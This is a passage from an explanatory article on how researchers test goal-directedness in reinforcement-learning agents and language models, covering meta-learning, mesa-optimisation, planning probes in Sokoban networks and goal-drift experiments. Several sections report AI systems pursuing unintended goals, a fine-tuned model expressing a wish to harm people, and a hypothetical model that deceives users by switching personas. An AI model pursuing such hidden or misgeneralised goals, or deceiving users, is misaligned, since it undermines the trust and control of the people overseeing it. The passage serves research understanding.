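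Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) trained networks in much the same way in *RL²*. They describe the weights as encoding a fast learning algorithm that a slow one found, and the activations as storing the fast algorithm's state on the current task.

The fast algorithm can give up immediate reward to gain information. In another experiment by Wang and colleagues, each episode offered eleven arms and lasted five trials. One of ten ordinary arms paid 5 and the other nine paid 1. The eleventh arm never paid more than 1, but the size of its payout indicated which arm paid 5. An ordinary arm chosen at random pays 1.4 on average, and the eleventh arm pays only 0.55. But a player who starts with the eleventh arm earns an average of 20.55 over the episode, compared with 11 for a player who tries the ordinary arms in turn until the 5 appears. The trained network started with the eleventh arm and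 then chose the arm that paid 5.

### The adaptation test within an episode

Wang and colleagues also used a task from neuroscience that happens to have the same numbers as the example of the mouse on the ice. Each action leads to its usual destination with probability 0.75 and otherwise to the other one. One destination gives a reward 90 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent, and the better destination changes at random between episodes.

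If we treat each trial as one round, moving the better destination at the start of an episode is a mechanism intervention, which the network can detect from its rewards. The frozen network adjusted its choices, but not when the researchers withheld the reward from its inputs. On this timescale the network is goal-adaptive, and changes in its activations replace the parameter changes that occur during training.

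The network also took slips into account. Suppose the mouse sets off to the left, slips to the right and finds cheese there. A habit of repeating whatever preceded a reward would send it left again, but a mouse that knew about the ice would now set off to the right. The network's choices matched the second pattern, although the algorithm that trained it was *model-free*, meaning it used no model of how the environment works. Wang and colleagues caution that this pattern has other possible explanations. For example, a fixed rule of switching after every rewarded slip would produce the same choices without predicting anything.

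However, the ice's probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 stayed the same in every episode, so training gave the network no reason to keep track of them, and it might well fail the test if someone reversed them. The bandit results also suggest that a meta-trained policy adapts best to the kinds of change that its training tasks contained. Networks trained on pairs of arms whose payout probabilities always added up to 1 did better on such pairs than networks trained on arms with unrelated probabilities, but worse on unrelated arms.

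A trained network can adapt in subtle ways after its weights are fixed. In one experiment, payout probabilities changed quickly in some episodes and slowly in others, and nothing in the network's inputs indicated which kind of episode it was in. Its choices still matched a higher learning rate in the fast episodes.

With more varied training, adaptation can carry over to unfamiliar tasks. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, trained a language model with 8 billion parameters on five games, including Minesweeper and blackjack. The model had three attempts at each puzzle, with the record of earlier attempts kept in its context, and received a reward for every success. For comparison, the researchers trained a copy on single attempts. They then tested both models on mazes and the code-breaking game Mastermind, which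 were not among the training games. The table shows the success rates on the third attempt.

| Task | Original model | Trained on single attempts | Trained on three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 22% | 45% | 55% |
| Mastermind | 27% | 21% | 59% |

The model trained on three attempts improved from one attempt to the next, although its weights no longer changed. The copy trained on single attempts levelled off or got worse. After a failed first attempt, the two trained models explored almost equally, reaching an average of 4.7 and 4.1 new states in their second attempt, compared with 1.6 for the original model. The larger difference between them therefore seems to be how well they used what they had found.

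It is less clear why ordinary reinforcement learning finds weights that can do this. *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that an answer requires understanding both how the trained network works internally and how its training proceeds.

### Learned optimisation

In 2019 Evan Hubinger and colleagues suggested in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* that training might produce a network that is itself an optimiser. They define an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. They call an optimiser produced by training a *mesa-optimiser*. Its objective need not be the loss or reward used to train it.

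A policy can pass the adaptation test without being an optimiser in this sense. The network with one activation switches sides when the reward moves, but it does not compare alternatives or represent an objective.

Researchers have looked for learned optimisation in transformers that continue a pattern from examples. Suppose the context contains the inputs 1 and 2 with their outputs, 3 and 6, followed by a new input, 3. A regression with one parameter, w, could start at w = 0 and take one step of gradient descent. If the loss is half the sum of the squared errors, its slope at w = 0 is −(1 × 3 + 2 × 6), or −15. With a learning rate of 0.2, the step moves w to 3, so the prediction for the new input is 9.

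A simple *attention layer*, the part of a transformer that combines information from different places in the context, can produce the same answer without calculating w. It multiplies the new input by each earlier input, uses the products to weight the earlier outputs, and adds up the results:

0.2 × [3 × (1 × 3) + 6 × (2 × 3)] = 9

*Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) presents evidence that training leads transformers to a construction of this kind. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023) extends the hypothesis to networks that predict the next item in a sequence, suggesting that these networks might repeatedly fit an internal model to the items so far. However, *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) proves that training produces exactly one step of gradient descent if the data meet a certain condition, but that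 in general the trained network does not perform ordinary gradient descent on this problem.

Even an exact match is optimisation only in a weak sense. The attention layer calculates a weighted sum that does not include the loss, so, like the least-squares formula, it would make the same predictions if somebody changed the loss after training. A single step from a fixed starting point is also hardly a search.

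### Plans inside a Sokoban network

Networks that play Sokoban provide better evidence of search. In this puzzle, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In 2019 Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced DRC, a recurrent network that learned to play Sokoban well through model-free reinforcement learning. It has no built-in planner or model of the game, yet it solves more levels if it has to wait a few steps before moving.

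In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) investigated whether such a network plans. By their definition, a planner forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and chooses its actions accordingly. To look for plans, they trained *linear probes*, which are simple classifiers that take a network's activations as input. For each square, one probe predicted whether a box would later leave it and in which direction, and another predicted whether the player would later step onto it and from which direction. The probes did far better than similar ones that used only the visible board, so the network had already computed much of the information needed to predict these moves.

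Across the whole board, these predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets until they met. Some early routes were impossible, and the network replaced them before acting on them. It also formed a new route when the researchers blocked the old one with a wall partway through a level.

Probes can pick up information that a network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also altered the plans directly. They built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the player, and another 200 with a short and a long route for a box. The network normally chose the short route. They changed its activations to mark the short route as unused and to point the first move along the long one. The table shows how often the network then took the long route to solve the level, for each of the three layers they changed. For comparison,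 they also made changes of similar size in random directions.

| Layer | Player's path, planned change | Player's path, random change | Box's route, planned change | Box's route, random change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The results for random changes varied widely, but the planned changes did better in every case. The plans therefore help cause the behaviour, although the evidence that the network evaluates them comes mostly from examples.

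In another set of levels, the obvious first push puts a box on a target but blocks a corridor that has another box at its far end. To solve at least half of these levels, the network did not need to wait if the corridor was 2 squares long, but it needed to wait two steps for a corridor of 10 squares and three steps for one of 14. We would expect this if a search had to work back from the far end.

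*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) traces how a network of the same design builds its routes. The network's activations form 96 channels, each a grid that matches the squares of the board. In 59 of them, a high value on a square means that a box or the player will leave that square in a particular direction. When the researchers erased what these 59 channels carried over from the previous step, the solve rate dropped by 57.6 per cent. It dropped by 10.5 per cent when they did the same to the other 37 channels, and by 41.3 per cent when they did it to 37 channels chosen at random from the 59.

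The weights between channels extend a route by passing a high value on to the next square. Walls produce negative values, which spread back along a blocked route and erase it, so another can replace it. Using this knowledge, Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that extend routes by 1.4, which kept longer routes stable and let a network trained on 10-by-10 boards solve a 40-by-40 board. They found the same kinds of channels and weights in four other networks.

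This is much closer to what Hubinger and colleagues described, because the network builds and rejects possible routes before it acts. But the network has no obvious separate objective that an engineer could replace. The goal of getting boxes onto targets seems to be built into where the routes begin and end.

The same weights also encode how boxes move. The network can plan around a new wall because it receives the wall as input. But if pushing a box to the right began to move it to the left, the frozen weights would presumably keep extending routes to the right. A network that plans may therefore fail an adaptation test. The network with one activation adapts when the reward changes sides, even though it does not plan.

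### Foraging in a larger world

In Sokoban, the network's channels line up with a small, fully visible board. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* looks for planning in ForageWorld, where it is harder to study. Each arena is a grid of up to 96 by 96 squares with a new layout, and the agent sees only the 9 by 11 squares around it. It has to find food and water, sleep, and avoid predators, and its reward depends on keeping its health, food, water and energy above half their maximum.

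With their weights frozen, the trained agents first explored a new arena in widening loops and later returned directly to food they had found. They preferred patches they had visited recently and where they had seen more cows, and avoided patches where they had met more predators. Networks without recurrence did much worse. The agents therefore selectively used information from earlier in the episode.

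The evidence for planning is that a decoder predicted the agent's position 50 to 100 steps ahead from its current activations, and did so better than a baseline based on how far agents move on average. But an agent that habitually turns back towards its starting point would also be partly predictable, even if it did not plan. Decoding a future position does not show that the network uses it to choose actions, whereas changing the Sokoban network's plans did show that the network used them.

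The decoder also worked only if the researchers had trained the network to report its position as well as to earn reward. Without this extra objective, decoding was no better than the baseline, and agents did worse in large arenas but not in small ones. In this case, reward alone produced agents that could forage but did not produce a usable record of position.

### How these abilities appear during training

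Bush and colleagues saved a copy of their Sokoban network every million steps for the first 50 million of its 250 million training steps. They trained new probes for each copy and counted how many of 1,000 levels it could solve only if it first waited five steps. Most of the information about future moves appeared early in training and then improved slowly. Copies with more accurate probes also benefited more from waiting. This correlation is weaker evidence than the results of altering the network's plans, because any two abilities that improve during training will tend to be correlated.

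The ForageWorld agents changed more abruptly. Early in training, they stayed near their starting point for long periods. After about 20,000 training iterations, they suddenly began to travel farther, make more tools and balance food against water, though their defences against predators improved gradually. Reward curves showed only part of these changes.

*Beyond Induction Heads* (2025) finds that, in small transformers, the ability to infer a task from examples develops in several phases, each with its own circuit. Earlier research had linked a different ability, copying an answer from the context, to a single jump in accuracy when a mechanism called an induction head forms.

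Training may also fail to produce an ability. In one of Wang and colleagues' experiments, the network saw the same two unfamiliar images throughout an episode and had to learn from its first choice which one was rewarding. With their better network design and the best settings, 43 per cent of training runs reached the highest possible performance, compared with 26 per cent for a simpler design. The runs within each group differed only in their random starting point, so the same training procedure and rewards do not always produce a policy that learns from one trial.

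### Running past the coin

A policy may plan or adapt well and still pursue something its designers did not intend. The best-known demonstration is *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) by Lauro Langosco and colleagues. They trained agents on 100,000 levels of CoinRun, a game in which the player runs and jumps past obstacles and monsters to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers later placed it at random, the agents still avoided the obstacles but often ran past the coin to the end. Placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels made this much less common.

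*Goal misgeneralisation* is the competent pursuit of an unintended goal in situations that differ from training. A simple policy-gradient update shows how it can arise. With R for the reward that followed action a, and h for the history before it, the update is

θ(new) = θ(old) + η R ∇ log π(a | h)

The reward only scales the change to the weights. As long as the coin is at the end, R is the same whether the network ran right because it detected the coin or because it always runs right. Which of these the network learns therefore depends on which is easier for it to learn.

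In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argues that reward shapes a policy without necessarily becoming its goal. Suppose someone trains a robot by pressing a reward button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot's computations at that moment mostly concern rubbish and bins, and the update strengthens those computations. The resulting policy might pursue tidy rooms, or something else that accompanied the reward, without aiming to get the button pressed.

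This argument is strongest for policies that neither receive the reward as an input nor predict it. A planner that chooses actions by their predicted reward does pursue reward, as long as its predictions are accurate. Wang and colleagues' bandit networks are another exception. The better arm changes from episode to episode, so no particular arm can be their goal, and without the reward signal they perform at chance. Given false rewards, such a network would presumably choose whichever arm those rewards favoured.

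Training can also favour reward-seeking when a policy can get more reward from something other than the intended outcome. If the robot could press the button itself, pressing it would bring more reward than tidying, and updates would strengthen whatever led to the pressing. But this happens only if the robot presses the button during training. Turner's argument therefore shows that a policy need not have reward as its goal, but it doesn't rule out that a particular policy does.

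### Preventing and predicting the wrong goal

One way to prevent goal misgeneralisation is to train on the levels that expose it. Suppose the coin is away from the end in one level out of a thousand, and collecting it earns a reward of 1. A policy that always runs to the end loses at most 0.001 on average, which training could easily fail to correct. In that one level, however, its regret may be as high as 1.

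*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that goal misgeneralisation can survive training that approximately maximises average reward, but not training that approximately minimises the largest expected regret. In grid-world experiments, ordinary training on random levels produced goal misgeneralisation, and methods that seek out high-regret levels were more robust to it. These methods did not always find the policy the theory calls for, and they can expose a wrong goal only in levels they can generate.

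Another approach, taken in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, is to predict the goal from the training history. The paper studies the agents that learned to find coloured shapes in mazes. The researchers gave each agent 100 choices between each pair of objects. A single score for each object correctly predicted which of the two the agent would reach more often in 89.7 per cent of the pairs not used to set the scores. The preferences were therefore fairly consistent, although nothing in training had required this. Shape usually mattered more than colour.

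To predict the scores, the researchers modelled an object's value as the sum of values for its features. In a simplified version, training raises the value of the target object to a fixed level, say 2, and divides the increase equally between its features. Suppose an agent trains first on red crosses and then on red diamonds:

| | Red | Cross | Diamond | Value of a red cross | Value of a red diamond |
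|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After red crosses | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| After red diamonds | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2 |

In the second stage, a red diamond is already worth 1 because it is red, so red and diamond each gain only 0.5. Crosses keep their value from the first stage. According to the model, the agent now prefers a red cross to the red diamond it trained on most recently, and in about 62 per cent of the cases where it reaches one of the two, it chooses the cross. If the stages had come in the opposite order, it would prefer the diamond. The real agents also kept values from their first stage, and they valued a new feature less when the object that had it also shared a feature with the earlier target.

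The full model allows some features to be easier to learn than others and allows agents to confuse features. It uses 57 fitted numbers to describe 298 agents, each with about 4.8 million parameters. When fitted only to agents trained in one stage, it predicted the preferences of agents trained in two. However, a version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order explains only a small part of the differences between agents.

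These agents all had the same network design, learned with the same algorithm and searched the same kind of maze. The researchers trained each one only once. Because random starting points made such a difference in Wang and colleagues' experiment, finding out how reliably a given training history leads to a given goal would require repeated runs.

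## Goal pursuit in language models trained to predict text

The agents that searched mazes for coloured shapes learned from reward, but a language model's training starts without reward, with the model learning to predict existing text. At each point in a document, the model gives every possible next token a probability. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that follows. If the next token is "pocket", the loss is 0.69 if the model gave it a probability of 0.5, and 0.11 if the model gave it 0.9.

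The document is fixed, so this loss depends only on the model's outputs and not on their effects, as in the regression fitted to past house prices. Such training does not favour steering anything. But many of the people who wrote the documents were pursuing goals, and predicting their words often means predicting what they will do next. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. A good continuation depends on what David wants, and in the one written by a model trained only on prediction, he gives Linda a lukewarm reference.

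### Goals that belong to characters

A goal that explains part of a text is not necessarily a goal of the model. Suppose a model continues the record of a chess game between two strong players. The same weights produce moves that help White and moves that help Black, so a utility function in which White wins would predict White's moves well and Black's badly.

On the simulation view, such goals belong to the characters that the model simulates. Marks and colleagues call their version the *persona selection model*. It holds that a language model learns to simulate many characters in pre-training, when it is trained to predict text. Post-training on dialogues between a user and an assistant then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. In the strictest version of the view, the network is like the laws of physics in a simulated world and has no goals of its own, though the Assistant may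 have them.

Some results of post-training fit this view. If developers train a model to answer ordinary programming requests with insecure code, in unrelated conversations it may start to express a wish to harm people. This does not happen if the training requests explicitly ask for insecure code, even though the code is essentially the same. Marks and colleagues attribute the difference to what can be inferred about the code's writer, who seems malicious in the first case and obedient in the second. They also note that outside dialogues, post-trained models behave much like purely predictive ones. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given the sentence "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual dialogue formatting, it continued the text as if it were part of a programming file instead of writing a poem.

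### Goals that belong to the model

The opposing view is that post-training can make the model itself goal-directed. The extreme version of this view holds that the network is an alien creature that plays the Assistant for its own purposes. Marks and colleagues accept that reinforcement learning can produce agency without characters, because networks that started with random parameters have learned superhuman chess and Go without human games. They think training a language model will more readily reuse the characters it already has, but that much more post-training would leave more room for something new.

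One experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.5 is hard to explain if the model only predicts text. In a message written for the test, a user offers one of two tasks, depending on a coin toss. Heads means calculating the chance of rolling a total of 7 with two dice, one of the model's most preferred tasks. Tails means writing a program for poisoning a city's water, one of its least preferred. The message breaks off just before the result, so the model has to continue the user's words, not the Assistant's. It continued with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. The preference appeared across 50 versions of the message, half of which swapped the two sides of the coin. Before post-training, the same model typically gave each side about 50 per cent.

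Swapping the sides changes which word leads to the preferred task, and the model's choice of word changes with it. This resembles an adaptation test, but the message states the change, so a fixed rule could respond to it, just as the frozen mouse responds to cheese it can see. The result also doesn't show whose preference it is. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits might carry over into text in other voices, or that the model might have learned to predict stories that end as the Assistant would prefer.

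A goal might also lie in how the model switches between characters. Suppose, in an example from Marks and colleagues, that developers train a model to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model could usually simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025. When someone asks about the Olympics, it could switch to Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. The system would then deceive the user even though neither character lies. Similarly, reward was the utility of the actor-critic system as a whole, but not of either part.

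A stronger experiment would give the coin to characters with different goals. If each character's coin tended to favour the outcome that character wanted, the goals would seem to belong to the characters. A goal of the model itself would be more plausible if every coin favoured the same outcome and this bias disappeared when both sides led to the same task. The evidence for such a goal would be strongest if the Assistant rejects the favoured outcome in ordinary dialogues, because leakage could not then explain the bias.

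### When results start to count

Reinforcement learning changes which outputs training favours. A model trained to predict text does best by reproducing the mistake in a beginner's failed proof, but a model rewarded for correct proofs gets no reward for making the same mistake. Training can also strengthen a useful choice, such as checking a calculation, even when the reward arrives thousands of tokens later.

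Tools let a language model's outputs affect its later inputs through the outside world, as a policy's actions do in a POMDP. The model writes a command, a program runs it and adds the result to the context, and the model writes its next command. It can learn from the results within an episode while its weights stay fixed. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (van Lier and Muñoz-Gil, 2024) requires something similar of any agent, whose actions and goals must always depend on its own history, abilities and environment, and must influence these in turn. The paper concludes that the language models of the time were not yet agents, but that larger systems built around them might be.

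It is unclear how much reinforcement learning shifts goals from the character to the model. Marks and colleagues did not notice their account becoming less predictive of behaviour during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they describe this as an intuitive impression. A reply in the online discussion of *the persona selection model* suggests that heavy reinforcement learning may distort the existing character instead of selecting a different one.

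### A language model in a grid

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* combines tests of behaviour with a search for beliefs and plans inside the model. The researchers gave GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model, a text map showing walls, a goal and its own position. The model reasoned in words and then moved one square up, down, left or right. The researchers used five grid sizes and six wall densities, from an open grid to a maze without loops, with ten grids for each combination and ten runs on each grid. They limited each run to 1.5 times the number of steps in the shortest route.

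Researchers measured how often the model made an optimal move, how random its moves were, and how far its choices differed from those of an optimal policy. Its moves became less accurate and more random as the grids became larger or more crowded.

| Grid size | Optimal moves | Density of walls | Optimal moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 by 7 | 97.3% | 0 (open) | 100% |
| 9 by 9 | 95.2% | 0.2 | 94.5% |
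| 11 by 11 | 84.1% | 0.4 | 88.9% |
| 13 by 13 | 79.4% | 0.6 | 87.3% |
| 15 by 15 | 78.7% | 0.8 | 84.4% |
| | | 1 (maze) | 66.6% |

Accuracy also fell steadily with distance from the goal up to about 20 steps, but the estimates for longer distances were noisy. When the researchers controlled for size and density, distance mattered only in the larger grids.

The tests that kept the difficulty constant are more informative about goals. Reflecting, rotating or transposing a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference to any measure. A habit of drifting to the right, for example, would probably have produced a difference.

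When the model needed a key to open a door on the way to the goal, it succeeded every time. When the researchers removed the door, which made the key useless, the model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs. In grids with two equally short routes, one of which had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key 67.3 per cent of the time, although an agent indifferent to keys should choose that route about half the time. The researchers suspect that the model learned from text about games that keys bring progress. The model reached the goal in 98.9 per cent of the runs without a door, so the problem was more what it pursued than how well it could navigate.

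### Beliefs and plans inside the model

To find out how the model represented the grid, the researchers trained probes to predict the contents of each square from the model's activations. A small neural network was right about 70 per cent of the time overall and 75.7 per cent of the time in 11-by-11 grids, compared with 39.1 per cent for a linear probe in grids of that size. The decoded maps were imprecise and often missed walls, but even in the largest grids they placed the model and the goal less than two squares from their true positions on average.

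The researchers then worked out the best moves on the decoded maps and found that, on average, 82.5 per cent of the model's moves were among them. Of the moves that were wrong in the real grid, 57.9 per cent were right on the decoded map, which suggests that the model was often pursuing the goal with mistaken beliefs about the grid. Some of this agreement would occur by chance. In an open area, two of the four moves usually shorten the route, so a wrong move has a fair chance of being right on a slightly different map. In mazes, where usually only one move is right, 37.4 per cent of the wrong moves were right on the decoded map.

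This comparison roughly tests the second of Biehl and Virgo's conditions, that a system's actions are the best ones given its beliefs. It doesn't test their first condition, that the beliefs update by Bayes' rule, because the model is given the whole grid at every step and has no hidden information to infer.

A separate decoder predicted the model's next ten moves all at once. It got the next move right 66.5 per cent of the time from activations recorded after the model had reasoned, compared with 41.5 per cent from activations recorded before. For sequences of five moves or more, the earlier activations worked better, but the decoder got all of the first five moves right only 7.3 per cent of the time. Random guessing would achieve 0.1 per cent, but this is easy to beat because routes often continue in the same direction for several steps.

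The evidence that the model uses this information is weak. The researchers replaced its activations with activations from a grid where they had moved the model or the goal. The model's moves changed only when they replaced activations in every layer at once, and only at certain places in the text. Changing a single layer at the places where the probes had read the map had no effect. In the Sokoban network, by contrast, altering a decoded plan in one layer usually changed the route.

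### Using the abilities it has

The grid experiments had no direct measure of how well the model could have done. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* provides one by testing the parts of a task separately. With R for a model's average result, R₀ for the average result of random choices, and R* for the average result if the model used its abilities fully, the score is

goal-directedness = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

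Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Random pairs average 15 cm, and the model would average 17 cm if it made full use of its abilities. If its towers average 16.5 cm, it scores 0.75, because it achieves 1.5 cm of the possible 2 cm gain over random choice. A clumsy model that scores 1 by making full use of its limited abilities might still have a low maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) for building tall towers.

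Estimating R* is the hard part. In this task, the blocks are 5 to 10 cm tall, and the model can measure them any number of times, but each reading has a random error of about 10 per cent. The researchers first asked each model only to estimate the height of one block and recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 towers, adding these errors to the true heights and choosing the two blocks that seemed tallest. Other tasks required dividing blocks into two towers of similar height, building the towers while a fifth of the actions went wrong at random, or doing all of this with unknown heights.

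The experiments covered eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, using three, four and five blocks and 30 runs for each setting. Most models did not fully use their abilities, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. The usual failure was measuring too little. Every model took fewer readings per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but it took only one reading of each and built a worse arrangement than it could have.

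Performance and goal-directedness did not always match. No model planned and built two towers perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored very high on goal-directedness because they did about as well as their abilities allowed. GPT-4 and GPT-4o scored lower because they were nearly perfect at building a specified arrangement but did no better than the others on the whole task.

To check whether longer contexts explained the results, the researchers also led the Gemini models through the parts one at a time in a single long context. The models generally did better this way than when they had to organise the same work themselves. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat but did not close the gap.

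A model with a low score may still be pursuing another goal. Developers often train models to be brief, and a model that trades accuracy for brevity may be fully directed at the combination of the two. The models ranked in a similar order across tasks, which suggests a stable trait, but all the tasks involved blocks, and the models date from early 2025 or before. The random slips are not an adaptation test, because they are object-level interventions.

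### Consistent errors and scattered errors

A model that falls short of its abilities might be pursuing some other goal or none in particular. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, try to distinguish these cases by running a model on the same task at least 30 times and dividing its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the average answer and the right one, and variance measures how widely the answers scatter around their average. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 14 has a mean squared error of 16, all from bias, so its incoherence is 0. A model that answers 6 half the time and 14 the other half has the same error, but all of it comes from variance, so its incoherence is 1.

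They applied versions of this measure to Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on multiple-choice questions and programming tasks. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the more incoherent its errors were. Difficulty explains part of this, since harder questions take longer, but the pattern also appeared between longer and shorter attempts at the same question, which were about equally accurate. Larger Qwen3 models made more coherent errors on easy questions and more incoherent errors on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was less clear.

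In another experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained transformers to imitate an optimiser moving downhill on a simple loss. With larger transformers, bias fell much faster than variance. They conclude that the transformers learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

A large share of variance in a model's error is evidence against a single, stable wrong goal, but a small share would not show that the model has one. A model that always chose the third option would have no variance, yet that alone would not mean it was pursuing anything, as with the robot that always turns left. The measure also works only when the right answer is known. Hägele and colleagues believe the training objectives suited their tasks, but they worry that bias would account for most of the error where developers reward the wrong thing.

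Vending-Bench has a language model run a simulated vending-machine business, in runs that can exceed 20 million tokens. According to *The Horizon Gap* (2026), capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model fell into a "meltdown" loop in some runs and rarely recovered. A full context window did not seem to be the cause. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) instead describes long-running agents' failures as systematic, with small errors compounding. An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time completes 100 dependent steps only 37 per cent of the time.

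That calculation assumes independent errors, but *World Model Science* (2026) reports that agents' errors about the state of their task are correlated over time and come in cascades. During a cascade, an agent might act consistently on one false belief for many steps, and in another run do the same with a different false belief. Its behaviour would then be coherent within each run but not between runs, so comparing final results across runs would miss that coherence. MacDermott and colleagues propose a definition that would capture it. They identify the goal behind each decision by which mechanism interventions the decision adapts to, and call an agent coherent to the extent that these goals are similar. None of these experiments measures coherence this way.

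### Keeping a goal when circumstances change

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, tested whether models keep a goal under pressure. Each model managed a simulated investment fund with instructions to maximise profit, while messages urged it to reduce emissions instead. If it invested its whole budget, its drift was the share it put in the wrong stocks. Over 30 steps, GPT-4o-mini drifted, but the newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B, barely drifted.

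The newer models did worse when they took over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the right goal. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further, and others seemed to recognise the goal but did not pursue it effectively. Unclear instructions caused some of the drift, since GPT-5-mini recovered fully only when told to use the whole budget, including stocks already held. Most models recovered much better in a second simulation, where the task was to decide the order of patients in an emergency room.

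Menon and colleagues also let each model pursue profit for 15 steps and then rewrote its original instructions to make low emissions the goal. Most of the models switched, but Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to. Qwen3-235B had also adopted another model's drift, and in both cases it continued the behaviour in the earlier steps. A habit of continuing the transcript, which training on prediction would produce, explains both results more simply than attachment to a goal does.

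These experiments change the instructions, the pressure or the history, whereas the adaptation test keeps the goal the same and changes the effects of actions. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026) comes closest to that test. The researchers gave seven language models pairs of software tasks with the same objective. Without telling the models, they changed the environment in the second task of each pair so that an assumption behind a successful approach no longer held. All the models did worse on the changed tasks, and doing well on the original tasks did not reliably predict adapting well.

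Telling the models about the change recovered a substantial part of the lost performance. The models had often failed because they had not detected the change, even though they could respond to it. Even so, success on a changed task would show only that a model had found another way to reach the stated result, not that the result was the reason for its actions.

### Criteria still untested

To establish that reason using Kenton and colleagues' procedure, researchers would cut the connection between the actions and the supposed goal. In the tower task, they could truthfully tell a model that a lottery would decide its score whatever it built. If the model still measured just as carefully, it would not be measuring to control the tower's height, at least not for the sake of the score. None of these experiments includes such a test.

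None of them calculate MEG either. MacDermott and colleagues doubted that measuring MEG on the text a model produces would reveal much, but an agent with tools also affects things outside its text, such as a fund's holdings, and MEG could be measured on those instead. None of them test the world-model theorems either. The grid researchers read beliefs from activations, whereas the theorems show how to recover a model of the environment from the points at which an agent changes its choice.

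The dispute between the simulation view and its rival also lacks a formal test. Jørgensen and colleagues' framework could provide one by treating the Assistant as a coarse model of the network. The Assistant's goals would then have to predict the network's behaviour under every permitted intervention, including changes to the prompt that assign the words to another character. The coin toss suggests that such a model would need to cover more than what the Assistant says.

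## How the verdict depends on the chosen variables, boundary and timescale

A causal model of a language model could have variables for the Assistant's words, for the words of other characters or for the network's activations, and each choice might reveal a different agent or none. The same is true of much simpler systems. In an example from Kenton and colleagues, a designer draws a blueprint for a thermometer, the blueprint determines which thermometer gets built, and the thermometer gives correct readings or it doesn't. Their procedure labels these variables differently depending on which of them the model includes:

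| Variables in the model | Decision | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correct readings | Blueprint | Correct readings |
| Thermometer, correct readings | Thermometer | Correct readings |
| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | Thermometer |

In general, if a model leaves out a utility, the variables that directly affect it become utilities. If a model leaves out a decision, the variables that the decision directly affects become decisions.

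The first two models do not contradict each other, because the thermometer's mechanism differs between them. In the model that includes the blueprint, the mechanism is how a blueprint becomes a thermometer, which would stay the same if people adopted a new temperature scale. In the model without the blueprint, the mechanism is how often each kind of thermometer gets built, which would change with the scale.

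The goal of the mouse on the ice can disappear from the model in the same way. If the model leaves out the cheese, no variable comes after the mouse's position, so the arrow from the ice to the mouse's rule becomes terminal. The mouse then appears to want to be on the right. This description works while the cheese is usually on the right, but when the cheese moves and the mouse relearns, its rule changes for a reason the model leaves out. The agent can disappear too, if the model includes only which way the mouse sets off and the tracks it leaves in the frost. The mouse wouldn't change its rule if the frost took tracks differently, so this model contains no decision.

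Kenton and colleagues recommend choosing variables that an experimenter knows exactly how to measure and set. Each variable's values should cover every possibility without overlapping, and no value of one variable should rule out a value of another by logic alone. These criteria exclude badly defined models but leave many good ones, and Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that a model's level of detail may affect whether the procedure finds an agent.

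### One learner, several boundaries

The small network with one activation shows how much the verdict can depend on the boundary and the timescale. Its activation, h, is a running average of which side recent trials favoured, and the network goes left when h is above zero. A researcher could count h as part of the learner or as an input to it, include or leave out the training that set the weights, and check the result after one trial or many.

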